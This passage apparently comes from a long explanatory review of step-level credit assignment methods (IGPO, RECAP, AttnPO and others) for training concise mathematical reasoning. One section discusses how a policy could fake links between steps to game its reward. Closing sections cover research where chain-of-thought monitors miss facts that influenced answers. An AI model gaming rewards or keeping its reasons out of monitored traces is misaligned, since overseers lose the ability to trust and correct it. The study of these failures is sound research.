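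Three checks support using the scores as a measure of influence. Removing the lowest-scoring steps from 50 correct traces preserved accuracy better than removing steps chosen by attention or by the model's uncertainty while writing, particularly when the researchers removed many steps. Unlearning high-scoring steps changed later answers much more often than unlearning low-scoring ones. Accuracy on 25 unrelated problems was similar in both cases, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the difference. However, unlearning "4 × 2 = 8" may have the more specific side effect of making the model less likely to write 8 for any reason, including as its answer.

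### Using the credit in training

Unlearning every step of every rollout would be far too slow. Li and colleagues therefore calculate ISC in advance for 1,000 correct traces from each model, and label the 40 per cent of all steps with the highest ISC as important. They then train a separate 4-billion-parameter model to predict the label from a step and the text before it. They chose the 40 per cent cutoff themselves, rather than basing it on a finding about how many steps models need. Raising it gave higher accuracy and longer responses, while lowering it gave shorter responses.

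Their training method, IGPO, starts from Arora and Zanette's length penalty, so a right answer earns a little less if it is long. A response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others in its group. In responses with right answers, IGPO then rescales this advantage step by step:

- If the advantage is positive, unimportant steps get only a fraction of it (0.5 for the 7B model and 0.7 for the 1.5B model).
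- If the advantage is negative, important steps get 0.
- All other steps keep the full advantage.

A response with a right answer can have a negative advantage if most of the others in its group are also right but shorter. Suppose one group has four right responses, with rewards of 0.96, 0.925, 0.925 and 0.89. A second group has three right responses, with rewards of 0.96, 0.925 and 0.89, and a wrong one with a reward of 0. The table shows what IGPO does with these groups in the 7B setting.

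| Response | Advantage | Important steps | Other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest, all four right | +0.047 | +0.047 | +0.023 |
| Longest, all four right | −0.047 | 0 | −0.047 |
| Longest right one, one of four wrong | +0.262 | +0.262 | +0.131 |
| The wrong one | −0.925 | −0.925 | −0.925 |

When every response is correct, IGPO directs the length penalty at steps that seem to do nothing. When some responses are wrong, redundant steps in a correct response still get a positive advantage, but a smaller one.

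The last row shows why IGPO leaves wrong responses alone. In the earlier example, the false "12 / 3 = 5" may well be the most influential step, and protecting it would remove the penalty from the mistake that caused the wrong answer. When the answer is right, an influential step is more likely to have helped, although it could still be an error that the model later corrected. The predictor's labels are also less trustworthy on wrong responses because it learned only from correct traces.

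### What IGPO achieved

Li and colleagues trained two models that had learned to reason from R1's outputs. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The AttnPO method scores steps by attention.

| Training | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 6,557 | 54.5% | 7,754 |
| Length penalty on the whole response | 73.7% | 4,233 | 62.2% | 4,046 |
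| AttnPO | 73.1% | 2,922 | 61.8% | 3,114 |
| IGPO | 73.9% | 2,491 | 62.9% | 3,319 |

On the 7B model, IGPO raised accuracy by 4.5 points and cut tokens by 62 per cent. The penalty on the whole response had already achieved 4.3 of those points, so IGPO mainly makes responses shorter, using 41 per cent fewer tokens than that penalty at about the same accuracy. A stronger penalty on the whole response would also have saved tokens, though probably with some loss of accuracy.

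The tie in accuracy depends on AIME 2025, where IGPO scored 42.6 per cent and the whole-response penalty 39.2. Over the other five benchmarks, IGPO averaged 80.1 and the penalty 80.6. IGPO scored lower on three of them, including MATH-500, where it scored 91.9 against 93.8. This suggests that IGPO removed some useful text along with the redundant steps.

ReasonEval scores validity and redundancy separately. It scored IGPO's traces as less redundant than AttnPO's on all six benchmarks and more valid on most.

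Results outside mathematics were mixed. On the GPQA science questions, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 49.2 to 47.9 per cent as its responses shrank from 8,153 to 4,029 tokens. Li and colleagues used a version of GPQA with only 198 questions, so the drop amounts to two or three questions and could be chance. Accuracy stayed about the same on a coding benchmark with 39 per cent fewer tokens and on a general knowledge test with 61 per cent fewer. The 1.5B model improved on GPQA from 27.9 to 33.1 per cent. Li and colleagues trained only on mathematics and note that tasks without clearly checkable answers need further research.

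It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires unlearning. An experiment on the 1.5B model replaced unlearning with a simpler test that perturbs the text of a step, and labelled the same share of steps as important. Accuracy was similar, but responses were longer. On a combined score for accuracy and tokens saved, the simpler test reached 0.80 and unlearning 0.90. A designer who can't run a separate round of unlearning for each labelled step could therefore get much of the benefit from the simpler test.

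## Tracing which steps later reasoning uses

Unlearning or resampling requires a separate experiment for each step. It takes less work to read the finished trace and note which earlier steps each step uses. These notes form a dependency graph, with links from each step to the later steps that use it. A step earns credit if the answer uses it, either directly or through other steps. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) used a language model to identify these links, either by listing all of a step's premises at once or by judging every pair of steps separately. Judging pairs takes 1,225 queries for a 50-step trace.

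Zhou and colleagues turned the graph into a training signal with a method called RECAP. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, reads the question, the numbered steps and the policy's final answer, but not the correct answer. It labels three kinds of link:

- Support means that the later step would be invalid, unjustified or impossible to follow without the earlier one.
- Context means that the earlier step supplies useful framing, such as a goal, that the later step could do without.
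- Restatement means that the later step only repeats the earlier one.

The instructions are to use as few links as possible, and only direct ones. Facts stated in the question need no link. This rule should leave S1 in the pens trace unlinked, because the numbers in S2 can come straight from the question.

### Passing credit back from the answer

RECAP gives the final answer a credit of 1 and works backwards. Each step splits its full credit among the steps it depends on, in proportion to the link weights. Support links have a weight of 1, restatement links have a weight of 0, and context links have a weight that the researchers tuned for each model, such as 0.5. In the pens trace, suppose S2 supports S3, S3 supports both S4 and the answer, and S4 gives context to the answer.

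1. The answer's two links have weights of 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5. It passes 1/1.5 = 0.67 to S3 and 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 to S4.
2. S4 depends only on S3, so it passes on its 0.33, which brings S3 to 1.
3. S3 depends only on S2, so S2 also gets 1.
4. No link leads from S1 or S5 to the answer, so both get 0.

The division in S2 gets as much credit as the multiplication in S3, although it is further from the answer. The check gets a third, and the restatement and the empty remark get nothing.

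Dividing a step's credit among the links that pass it on prevents what Zhou and colleagues call an "in-degree hack". If every link passed on the step's full credit, each new check that used S3 would raise S3's credit. Because the credit is divided, no step can have more than 1.

But the division also cancels a link's weight when a step has only one parent. If S4's link to S3 were context instead of support, S4 would still pass on 0.33 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.33. So a line that only gives context for the next one can get full credit if the next line depends on nothing else. Zhou and colleagues note that only the ratios between the weights matter, but their formula makes no exception for steps with one parent.

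For a step whose only link is a restatement, the formula gives 0/0. If credit stopped there, a closing line such as "So the answer is 8" could leave S2 and S3 with no credit. The labelling instructions avoid this case because they don't count a line that extracts the answer as a restatement.

The labelling format also treats the final answer differently from my example's neat set of links would suggest.

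The annotator lists only the steps that directly produce the answer and doesn't assign types to those links. S4 doesn't produce the 8, so in practice it would probably get 0 instead of 0.33.

In traces from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at least half of all steps had the full credit of 1 and 12.9 per cent had none, so the graph mostly separates a minority of unused steps from the rest, which it treats alike. In the longer traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned to reason from R1's outputs, the median credit was 0.39 and 27.0 per cent of steps had none.

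### Combining credit with progress

In the trace with "12 / 3 = 5", the false line would get full credit from the graph. RECAP therefore also measures progress, like SWAP, as the gain in the correct answer's average log-probability. It combines the two as

M = credit × exp(α × gain)

when the response has a positive advantage. When the advantage is negative, the sign of the gain flips, so that helpful steps are penalised less and harmful ones more. Dividing M by its average over the response's tokens gives a weight w, and the step's advantage is

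[(1 − β) + β × w] × A

where A is the advantage that GRPO would give every token. The table applies this to the pens trace with A = 0.9, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, treating the chances of success as the policy's probabilities for the answer 8 and the steps as equally long.

| Step | Credit | Gain | w | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.63 |
| S2 | 1 | 0.29 | 2.23 | 1.23 |
| S3 | 1 | 0.20 | 2.13 | 1.21 |
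| S4 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| S5 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.63 |

The average is still 0.9, so RECAP only redistributes the advantage within the response. S1 and S5 keep 70 per cent of the advantage, so training still makes them more likely, but less strongly than the useful steps. RECAP has no length penalty.

In wrong responses, the formula can penalize a redundant step less than a useful one. Suppose the model writes S1 and S2 and then "4 × 2 = 6", which lowers its probability for 8 from 0.80 to 0.05. With A = −1.5 and the gain limited to between −2 and 2, as in the experiments, the false line gets −2.07, the correct division −1.38 and the restatement −1.05. The mistake gets the largest penalty, as intended, but the division gets a larger penalty than the restatement.

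### Results on two models

Zhou and colleagues trained both models on about 2,000 competition problems for 60 training steps. The table gives accuracy, with average tokens in brackets. LEASH adjusts a length penalty during training to reach a target length. DDCA penalises length only in correct responses, depending on the question's difficulty.

| Model and training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
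|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, GRPO | 84.4% (354) | 72.2% (641) | 24.2% (1,529) | 8.8% (1,405) |
| Qwen2.5-Math, simple length penalty | 82.2% (308) | 70.2% (534) | 26.2% (1,333) | 6.2% (1,037) |
| Qwen2.5-Math, RECAP | 87.7% (246) | 74.2% (524) | 26.7% (1,401) | 12.5% (1,098) |
| R1-Distill, before training | 87.4% (463) | 84.7% (2,488) | 43.8% (6,628) | 27.9% (6,837) |
| R1-Distill, GRPO | 90.1% (518) | 82.3% (1,347) | 39.2% (4,856) | 25.4% (4,432) |
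| R1-Distill, DDCA | 91.9% (670) | 88.3% (1,951) | 45.8% (5,644) | 32.1% (5,964) |
| R1-Distill, LEASH | 92.0% (666) | 88.5% (1,983) | 45.0% (5,666) | 32.1% (5,840) |
| R1-Distill, RECAP | 92.1% (599) | 87.4% (1,513) | 44.2% (4,895) | 30.8% (4,659) |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RECAP used 8 to 31 per cent fewer tokens than GRPO and was 2.0 to 3.7 points more accurate. On every benchmark, it was the most accurate method tested, although the simple length penalty gave shorter responses on both AIME sets.

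The results on the distilled model are more mixed. GRPO gave shorter responses on all four benchmarks, but its accuracy was 2.0 to 5.4 points lower. DDCA and LEASH were more accurate than RECAP on the three harder benchmarks, but RECAP used 13 to 24 per cent fewer tokens. The accuracy gaps on AIME are smaller than the variation between repeated samples from the same model. On GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, RECAP made responses longer than before training.

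The distilled model's traces also had to be divided differently. Splitting at blank lines cut a typical trace into 174 fragments, and about 29 per cent of the dependency graphs failed because Haiku ran out of room to list the links. Merging fragments until each trace had at most 50 steps solved this. But the merged steps averaged about 150 tokens, so a single credit score could cover both useful and redundant text.

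RECAP took about 510 seconds per training step on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 300 for GRPO. Measuring progress took 149 of the extra seconds, and labelling the links took 61.

### What the graph contributes

To test whether the graph mattered, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the credit scores among the steps of each response. This kept the spread of the scores the same but assigned them to the wrong steps. The averages below, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, weight each problem equally, so GSM8K accounts for 70 per cent of each average. The GRPO row applies the same weighting to the results above.

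| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.0% | 466 |
| RECAP | 81.90% | 352 |
| RECAP without the graph | 78.30% | 459 |
| RECAP without progress | 81.32% | 370 |
| RECAP with shuffled credit | 79.10% | 340 |
| RECAP with random credit | 78.45% | 343 |

Shuffling lowered accuracy by 2.80 points, which supports the claim that the links contain useful information. But responses with shuffled credit were slightly shorter than with the real graph, and 27 per cent shorter than under GRPO, which had the same accuracy. The reduction in length therefore doesn't depend on giving credit to the right steps. It is unclear why uneven weights alone would shorten responses, but any claim that a necessity-based method shortens traces needs a control like this one.

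The accuracy gain is also sensitive to tuning. In a separate comparison with α at 1 instead of 0.5, RECAP averaged 79.5 per cent, close to the results with shuffled credit. On the validation problems, relying entirely on the step weights (β = 1) gave 44.3 per cent, about the same as the 44.9 per cent from ignoring them (β = 0). On the distilled model, context weights of 0.75 and 1 gave identical validation accuracy, so there is no evidence that separating context from support helps that model.

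Zhou and colleagues also counted dead-end steps, which have no path to the final answer. In annotations by three models, dead ends made up 5.4 to 5.7 per cent of RECAP's steps, compared with 9.6 to 13.6 per cent for the simple length penalty and 19.5 to 25.3 per cent for GRPO. Two of these models were not used in the training.

Some of this drop may come from merging steps, because a dead end inside a larger step doesn't show up in the graph. Across the four benchmarks, RECAP's responses averaged 4.0 steps and GRPO's 8.2, but RECAP's used only a quarter fewer tokens, so the average step grew from about 57 tokens to 88.

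Counting equations avoids this problem. During training, tokens per response fell by 23.7 per cent and equations by 24.5 per cent. In correct responses, tokens per equation barely changed, from 36.4 to 36.8. A manual count of operations such as substitutions, calculations and checks showed the same pattern, so the model was leaving out operations rather than writing the same ones more compactly.

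### Attention as a cheaper signal

RECAP needs an outside model to label the links, while AttnPO uses attention weights from the policy itself. When a language model writes a token, components called attention heads assign a weight to each earlier token, which determines how much information the head takes from it. Reasoning models usually write a short final solution after their trace. AttnPO scores each step in the trace by how much attention the solution's tokens give it, averaged over the step's tokens.

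Most heads are no use for this. To find the ones that are, the researchers chose 300 questions that a 1.5B model answered correctly at least seven times out of eight. Three judging models then labelled the steps of a right response to each question, using this rubric:

- Necessary steps advance the solution. They include analysing the problem, planning, calculating, recalling facts and stating the answer. Checks and changes of method count if they correct an error, resolve a real uncertainty or add missing justification.
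- Redundant steps include the unneeded checks, repeat derivations and unproductive errors described earlier, as well as reflection that adds nothing.
- Uncertain steps mix necessary and redundant content, explore something relevant off the main line, or are otherwise borderline.

The judges see the whole trace and know that its answer is right. They would call the check in S4 redundant because S3 was correct. If S3 had given 6, the same check could have exposed the mistake and counted as necessary.

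Among steps on which all three judges agreed, the best head scored the necessary step above the redundant one in 95 per cent of pairs for the 1.5B model and 96 per cent for the 7B model. The scores also seemed to work on harder problems. Removing the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of steps from correct AIME traces hardly changed the model's success at writing a final solution, while removing the highest-scoring 30 per cent reduced it.

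In training, AttnPO adjusts advantages much as IGPO does, but it uses attention scores to determine which steps count as important. According to the paper's text, AttnPO starts reducing positive advantages later on hard questions, but the printed formula makes the reduction start earlier, so anyone implementing the method should check the released code.

AttnPO raised average accuracy by 7.3 points on the 1.5B model and 2.9 points on the 7B model, while cutting tokens by 61 and 55 per cent. As the comparison with IGPO showed, the length penalty alone was slightly more accurate, so using attention only shortened the output, by a further 23 and 31 per cent. On the 1.5B model, reducing the positive advantages alone lowered accuracy from 62.2 to 60.5 per cent, and protecting high-scoring steps raised it to 61.8.

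Computing the scores added almost no training time. But Zhou and colleagues object that attention, like answer likelihood, may miss preparatory steps. The heads could also change once the reward depends on them. They stayed stable over 1,000 training steps with the length penalty, but the reward in that test did not use attention.

### How well judges agree on usefulness

Both methods depend on models' judgements of what a step contributes, RECAP in every update and AttnPO when choosing its heads. To check Haiku's links, Zhou and colleagues had three stronger models label 800 traces. Pairs of these models agreed on 75 to 85 per cent of the links. Haiku matched the majority label on 77.0 per cent, but it recognised restatement much less reliably than support. Its F1 scores were 83.0 for support, 51.3 for restatement and 35.4 for context. The test had no human labels, so it can't detect mistakes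 that all the models share.

A worse annotator can make the method harmful. Qwen3-32B produced valid graphs almost every time but matched the majority on only 41.9 per cent of links, so checking that an annotator follows the format is not enough. When its labels replaced Haiku's in training, accuracy was 82.2 per cent on GSM8K and 69.2 per cent on MATH-500, below plain GRPO on both. Haiku's labels gave 84.6 and 73.2 per cent with the same settings, which the researchers had not fully tuned.

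AttnPO's judges reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59 on the 1.5B model's traces and 0.64 on the 7B model's, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The researchers chose easy questions because exploration on hard ones can look redundant but still contribute to the solution. Agreement would probably be lower on hard questions, where a wrong label matters most.

The lowest agreement comes from question answering with a search engine. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) had QwQ-32B label steps as good or bad and told it to mark any step that added no information as bad. Claude Opus 4.7 then labelled 500 steps by the same rules. The table includes Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance agreement.

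| Type of step | Steps | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 200 | 91.0% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77.1% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56.0% | 0.12 |

The two models agreed on reasoning steps little more often than chance would predict. Kim and colleagues say this is because deciding whether a thought provides "new useful information" is subjective. The sample is small. The low agreement hardly affects their own method, because reasoning steps made up only 0.5 per cent of its training data, but nearly every step in a mathematical trace is a reasoning step.

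Noisy judgements of usefulness can still help in training. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that labels steps as useful, mechanical, redundant, reversions or errors. Correct responses get a higher reward when a larger share of their steps is useful, and wrong responses get none. Adding this reward to an earlier training stage cut an 8B model's average response from 6,948 to 5,815 tokens and left accuracy about the same (66.4 per cent, compared with 65.9). Separate judging models rated 64.5 per cent of the model's steps useful, up from 60.7.

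### Whether a model could fake the links

A policy could learn to mention earlier steps to make them look used. Suppose S2 began "Using the price and quantity noted above". If the annotator linked S2 to S1, S1's credit would rise from 0 to 1, even if the link were only a context link, because S2 has no other parent and the link's weight cancels. In the earlier calculation, S1's advantage would rise from 0.63 to 1.01 and S2's would fall from 1.23 to 1.06.

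Sharing out credit doesn't prevent this, because the fake link passes on credit that S2 already holds. But the incentive is weaker than under a sum of step scores, because the response's average advantage stays the same. RECAP's rule about facts from the question should also exclude this link, if the annotator applies it.

Zhou and colleagues' results show no clear sign that their policy learned to disguise padding. It produced fewer apparent dead ends, as a policy that disguised padding would, but it also used a quarter fewer tokens and equations, which disguising padding would be unlikely to cause. However, they trained for only 60 steps, and some of the PRM exploits described earlier took several hundred steps to appear.

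The risk is greater when the policy declares its own links. In Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*,

 the policy writes a list of parent steps next to each step and earns reward for the share of steps that lead to the answer. A model could name the previous step as the parent every time and get full marks on that measure. The method stops a good graph from making up for a wrong answer, but its reward doesn't check whether the links in a right answer are real.

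Rewards for mentioning the right terms have a similar weakness. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) rewards overlap between a trace and a known path through a database of facts. It describes a common failure in which policies lengthen their output until they happen to mention terms on the path, and it includes an incentive against excessive length.

One way to check whether a later step uses an earlier one is to change the earlier step and see whether the later one changes too. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (2026) does this by substituting premises in simple logic puzzles. With GPT-4o on 50 problems, the method identified the true dependencies with an F1 of 0.806. If S2 were changed to "12 / 3 = 6" and the model then wrote "6 × 2 = 12" in S3, that would show that S3 uses S2. But a model might also follow a false restatement in S1 even if it never needed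 the restatement, so the test can show that a step was used but not that it was necessary.

Another safeguard is to require that a step add new content, as well as being cited by later steps. *GraphPO* (2026) groups equivalent states of reasoning from different rollouts, rewards a step for raising the success rate, and reduces the reward if the step ends in much the same state as it began. A restatement would therefore receive little reward, even if later steps cited it often.

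For agents that work in a computer terminal, a program can record the dependencies directly. *Credit Where It Matters* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) logs which files each command reads and writes, then traces back from the files, ports and processes that the task's checker inspects. If a command writes ten lines and six of them contribute to what the checker reads, the command gets a credit of 0.6. A command that printed a file path used in that write gets half that, 0.3. Reusing a value from the task description doesn't count as a dependency, much as RECAP ignores facts from the question.

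DepGPO beat GRPO by 4.3 to 14.5 points in eight comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In one comparison, a 9B model scored 25.2 per cent with DepGPO, 11.1 with GRPO and 15.3 before reinforcement learning. Giving full credit to every command that wrote something, whether or not the checker depended on it, lowered the DepGPO score to 18.7. An agent could still earn credit by printing a path just to reuse it, but a passing mention in its reasoning would earn none. Unlike terminal commands, written mathematics leaves no record of what each step read.

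## When an unnecessary step is worth keeping

Knowing exactly which steps an answer used isn't enough to decide which steps a model should write. The tests described so far measure what a step contributed to one answer to one problem, often using the correct answer. The model doesn't have that answer when it decides whether to check a result or try another method. People also read traces for reasons other than getting the answer.

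### Checks that find no error

Suppose a model makes an error on 10 of every 100 problems and then checks its work. The check fixes 8 of those 10 errors and never makes a right answer wrong.

| Problems | Before the check | After the check | Did the answer need the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | right | right | no |
| 8 | wrong | right | yes |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | no, because the check missed the error |

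The model gets 98 of 100 problems right with checks and 90 without them, so only 8 of the 98 correct traces needed their check. In the other 90, the check is like S4 in the pens trace, and a test that works backward from the answer, such as AttnPO's rubric, will label it redundant.

The label does no harm by itself. If a check received a reward of 1 for repairing an error and 0 otherwise, its average reward would be 0.08, exactly what it adds to accuracy. But penalizing redundant steps can discourage useful checks. If each redundant check in a correct response reduces the reward by p, the average reward is 0.98 − 0.90p with checks and 0.90 without them. These are equal when p is 0.08/0.90, or about 0.09. With a penalty of 0.1, the model gets a higher average reward by never checking, and its accuracy drops to 90 per cent.

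Progress has the same weakness. The text before a check already contains a right or wrong result, and rollouts from that point show which it is, though the model doesn't know this when it decides to check. The check's progress is therefore about zero in 90 of the 98 correct traces. SWAP puts most of its length penalty on steps with small gains, so it would penalise the check in any of those 90 traces that were longer than the median.

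A designer could instead credit a check with its expected value, the average benefit of checking in similar situations. If a check lowers the reward by 0.02 and repairs 80 per cent of errors, it is worth writing whenever the chance of an error exceeds 0.02/0.80, or 2.5 per cent. A model should therefore check its number-base conversions if it gets a tenth of them wrong, but not 4 × 2 if it gets that wrong once in a thousand times. The objection is to judging each check by its own result, so a reward can still discourage kinds of checks that rarely find errors.

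### Estimating a check's value from past checks

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come close to this idea in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, but they intervene while the model is answering instead of training it. They had GPT-5 label the steps in traces from four open models on mathematics benchmarks. Steps that reflected on the reasoning often made up at least a third of a trace. For Qwen3-8B, 40 to 58 per cent of these reflective steps rechecked earlier results, and about 85 to 95 per cent of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

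Their method keeps a pool of 10,000 past rechecks, each labelled by whether it found an error. When the model starts a new recheck, the method looks up the 30 most similar ones. If more than 80 per cent of those found no error, it inserts a sentence telling the model that the result needs no further checking. The researchers compared this with inserting the sentence at every recheck. The table lists the results from the hardest benchmark to the easiest, averaged over three models.

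| Benchmark | Normal accuracy | Change if all rechecks are suppressed | Change if past results decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 58.5% | −3.1 points | −1.2 points |
| AIME 2024 | 70.4% | −1.7 points | +1.3 points |
| OlympiadBench | 77.1% | −1.1 points | 0.0 points |
| MATH-500 | 94.5% | −1.8 points | +0.2 points |
| AMC23 | 94.8% | −1.5 points | 0.0 points |

Suppressing every recheck lowered accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, so rechecks have some value even though most of them find nothing. The loss was largest on AIME 2025, but otherwise it didn't clearly grow with difficulty. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, which raised the number of wrong answers by about a third. Suppression shortened traces by about 19 per cent on MATH-500 and 10 per cent on AIME 2025.

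Letting past results decide avoided most of the loss and kept most of the saving. However, a threshold of 80 per cent considers only how often checks change nothing, and ignores how much a repaired error is worth. In the invented example, it would suppress every check because 92 per cent of them change nothing, and accuracy would fall by 8 points. Long and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the threshold until about 95 per cent, as one would expect if rarely useful checks are still worth having. The predictor in IGPO has a similar limitation. Its raw probability could serve as an advance estimate because it is based only on the text up to a step, but turning that probability into a yes-or-no label discards small chances of a large benefit.

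Checks can also turn right answers into wrong ones, which the invented example ignored. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a rule for when to act on a suspected error. Let R be the share of wrong answers that a retry repairs and D the share of right answers that it spoils. If a fraction q of the flagged answers are wrong, retrying them repairs a fraction qR and spoils a fraction (1 − q)D, so it raises accuracy only when q exceeds D/(R + D). With R at 0.80 and D at 0.05, q must exceed 5.9 per cent. Retrying every answer in the invented example would still raise accuracy, since 10 per cent are wrong, but only to 93.5 per cent instead of 98.

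The same study found no way of acting on its detector's flags that significantly improved accuracy. The detector looked for false equations, and 67.1 per cent of failed traces contained none. It flagged traces with the wrong plan less often than correct traces. Recalculating each line does not fix such failures, so a reward for checking would have to favour checks of the plan itself.

### Checks on easy and hard problems

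Models don't seem to check where it helps most. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that they reflect more on easier problems than on harder ones, and Long and colleagues also found the highest share of reflective steps on MATH-500. *TRACES* (2026) counts verifying and concluding steps before and after the first right answer. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, correct traces averaged 0.25 such steps before that answer and 10.3 after it. The number before it rose with difficulty. This measure also relies on hindsight, but the 41-to-1 ratio on the easiest problems suggests that many of the later steps could be cut.

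Stopping at the first answer cuts too much. Long and colleagues report that it shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 30 per cent but lowered the model's average accuracy from 84.7 to 80.9 per cent. They suspect that it also removed changes of strategy, which their own method keeps. Chen and colleagues likewise found that keeping a second solution from QwQ preserved more accuracy than stopping after the first.

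Training a model to check less can work better than interrupting it with an inserted sentence, because a model in training can learn which checks to drop or make fewer errors to begin with. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage that encourages a model to keep unnecessary self-verification to a minimum. The resulting models matched the base model's accuracy at all five difficulty levels of MATH-500 and still wrote longer responses to harder problems. This result is the best evidence against the worry that removing checks lowers accuracy, although MATH-500 is easy for such a model and leaves little room for a loss to show.

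### Attempts that the model abandoned

Abandoned attempts raise the same issue. Suppose a problem has two plausible methods, only one works, and the model can't tell which. A model that always sticks with its first choice solves half of these problems, while one that switches when it gets stuck could solve nearly all of them. A necessity test would label the first attempt redundant in half of the switching model's successful traces. Penalising that attempt might teach the model to choose better, if the problem contains some clue about which method works, but it might also teach the model not to switch.

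A failed attempt can make a model's later reasoning worse if its text stays in the trace. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) cut reasoning traces off after a failed branch and had the model continue eight times, with the branch either kept or deleted. Deleting it raised the chance of a right answer by roughly 8 to 14 per cent for both models tested. The study concludes that long failed branches bias what the model tries next, even after it has backtracked.

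This is good evidence for clearing failed attempts out of the text a model continues from. It is weaker evidence against making attempts, because the researchers already knew which branches had failed. In the two-method example, suppose the text left over from a failed first attempt cut the second's chance of success from 100 to 86 per cent. A model that switches methods would still solve 93 per cent of the problems, compared with 50 per cent for a model that doesn't switch.

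Deleting every abandoned branch would occasionally remove the solution. *ARBOR* (2026) tracks the states of a problem that a model visits, and finds that in the 24 Game, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the abandoned branch held the trace's own solution in 6.9 per cent of cases.

Models also revisit ideas they have rejected. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, revisiting a wrongly rejected idea led to the model's submitted answer in 33.4 per cent of cases, compared with 1.1 per cent for a correctly rejected one. In the 24 Game, the figures were 2.0 and 0.5 per cent. Revisiting a rejected idea is usually pointless but sometimes very useful, and the model can't easily predict which.

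Compressing finished traces can lose this kind of material. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a failed attempt to teach concise reasoning by training a model to imitate compressed traces. Useful self-corrections sometimes scored low, so the compression discarded them along with redundant detours. The paper recommends reinforcing parts of intact traces by different amounts instead. RECAP does this, and its traces had far fewer dead ends than GRPO's with no loss of accuracy. At least some abandoned attempts therefore appear avoidable, but these experiments don't show how many a model needs on problems it finds very hard.

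### Steps that only a reader needs

If a model can already answer a question without writing anything, it makes almost no progress at any step. A reward based on progress would then give it hardly any credit for an explanation, even if a pupil would need all of it.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose two measures of a reasoning trace. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. They prompt a language model to score both, and report high scores for several frontier models on difficult benchmarks. For the pens question, the line "4 × 2 = 8" alone is legible but has poor coverage, because it doesn't explain where the 4 came from.

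In a proof, the written argument is the product. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a proof-writing model that DeepSeek trained using a second model to verify its proofs instead of checking final answers. The writer earns reward for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before finishing. Another check tests whether the problems the verifier reports are real, since a verifier that reports false gaps would push the writer to justify steps that need no justification. Under such a reward, a line that proves an obvious lemma can be worth writing even if the model would have reached the conclusion without it.

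The usual reply is that a designer can reward a short trace and, separately, a complete final solution, since reasoning models already write one after their trace. This suits a pupil or a mathematician, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the model really reached its answer, because a solution written afterwards may not describe that.

### Traces as evidence of why a model acted

AI developers use monitors, usually other language models, to check traces for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that this works partly because a model has to write out its reasoning when a task is hard enough, but warns that the written reasoning is not guaranteed to be complete. This argument might seem to favour necessity-based credit, because if a monitor can rely on the steps a model needs, removing the others should make the trace easier to read without losing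 anything important.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested the first half of that reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave models difficult classification tasks, such as diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's record. A trace counted as necessary if the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the right diagnosis without one. They then removed one fact at a time from the record and compared large samples of traces written with and without that fact.

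Suppose the model is right 50 times in 100 with a fact and 40 times in 100 without it. At least 10 of the 50 right answers, or 20 per cent, must have depended on the fact. If the fact appears as a reason in only 2 per cent of the traces with right answers, the monitorability score is 0.02/0.20, or 0.1. A score below 1 means the fact's influence appears in the traces less often than it occurred.

On the thyroid task, two facts in the patient's record scored close to zero for Qwen3-8B. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of correct answers, and a query about thyroxine influenced at least 24 per cent. The traces were necessary, but they almost never gave either fact as a reason.

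The model may have needed the trace for other parts of the diagnosis, with these facts influencing its answer only at the end. To test this, the researchers took traces written without a fact and added the fact at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7 per cent of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence therefore seems to have worked through the written reasoning, without appearing in it.

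The tasks were harmless, and the largest model had 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, probably with a stricter kind of necessity, in which monitors performed almost perfectly. They expect traces to become monitorable when a model has to devote a long stretch of computation to the thing being monitored.

For someone designing a reward, the result means that a step can be informative about the model's reasons without being necessary for the answer. Suppose a model writes that the patient's sex made a diagnosis more likely. That could be exactly the information a monitor needs. But if the model can use the fact without writing the sentence, removing the sentence won't change the answer, and a removal test would label it redundant.

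### Whether shorter traces are less informative

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measured what length pressure does to traces. They trained three open models on competition mathematics with three kinds of pressure:

- a fixed limit on the length of a response
- a target length stated in the prompt
- a reward for being shorter than other responses to the same question

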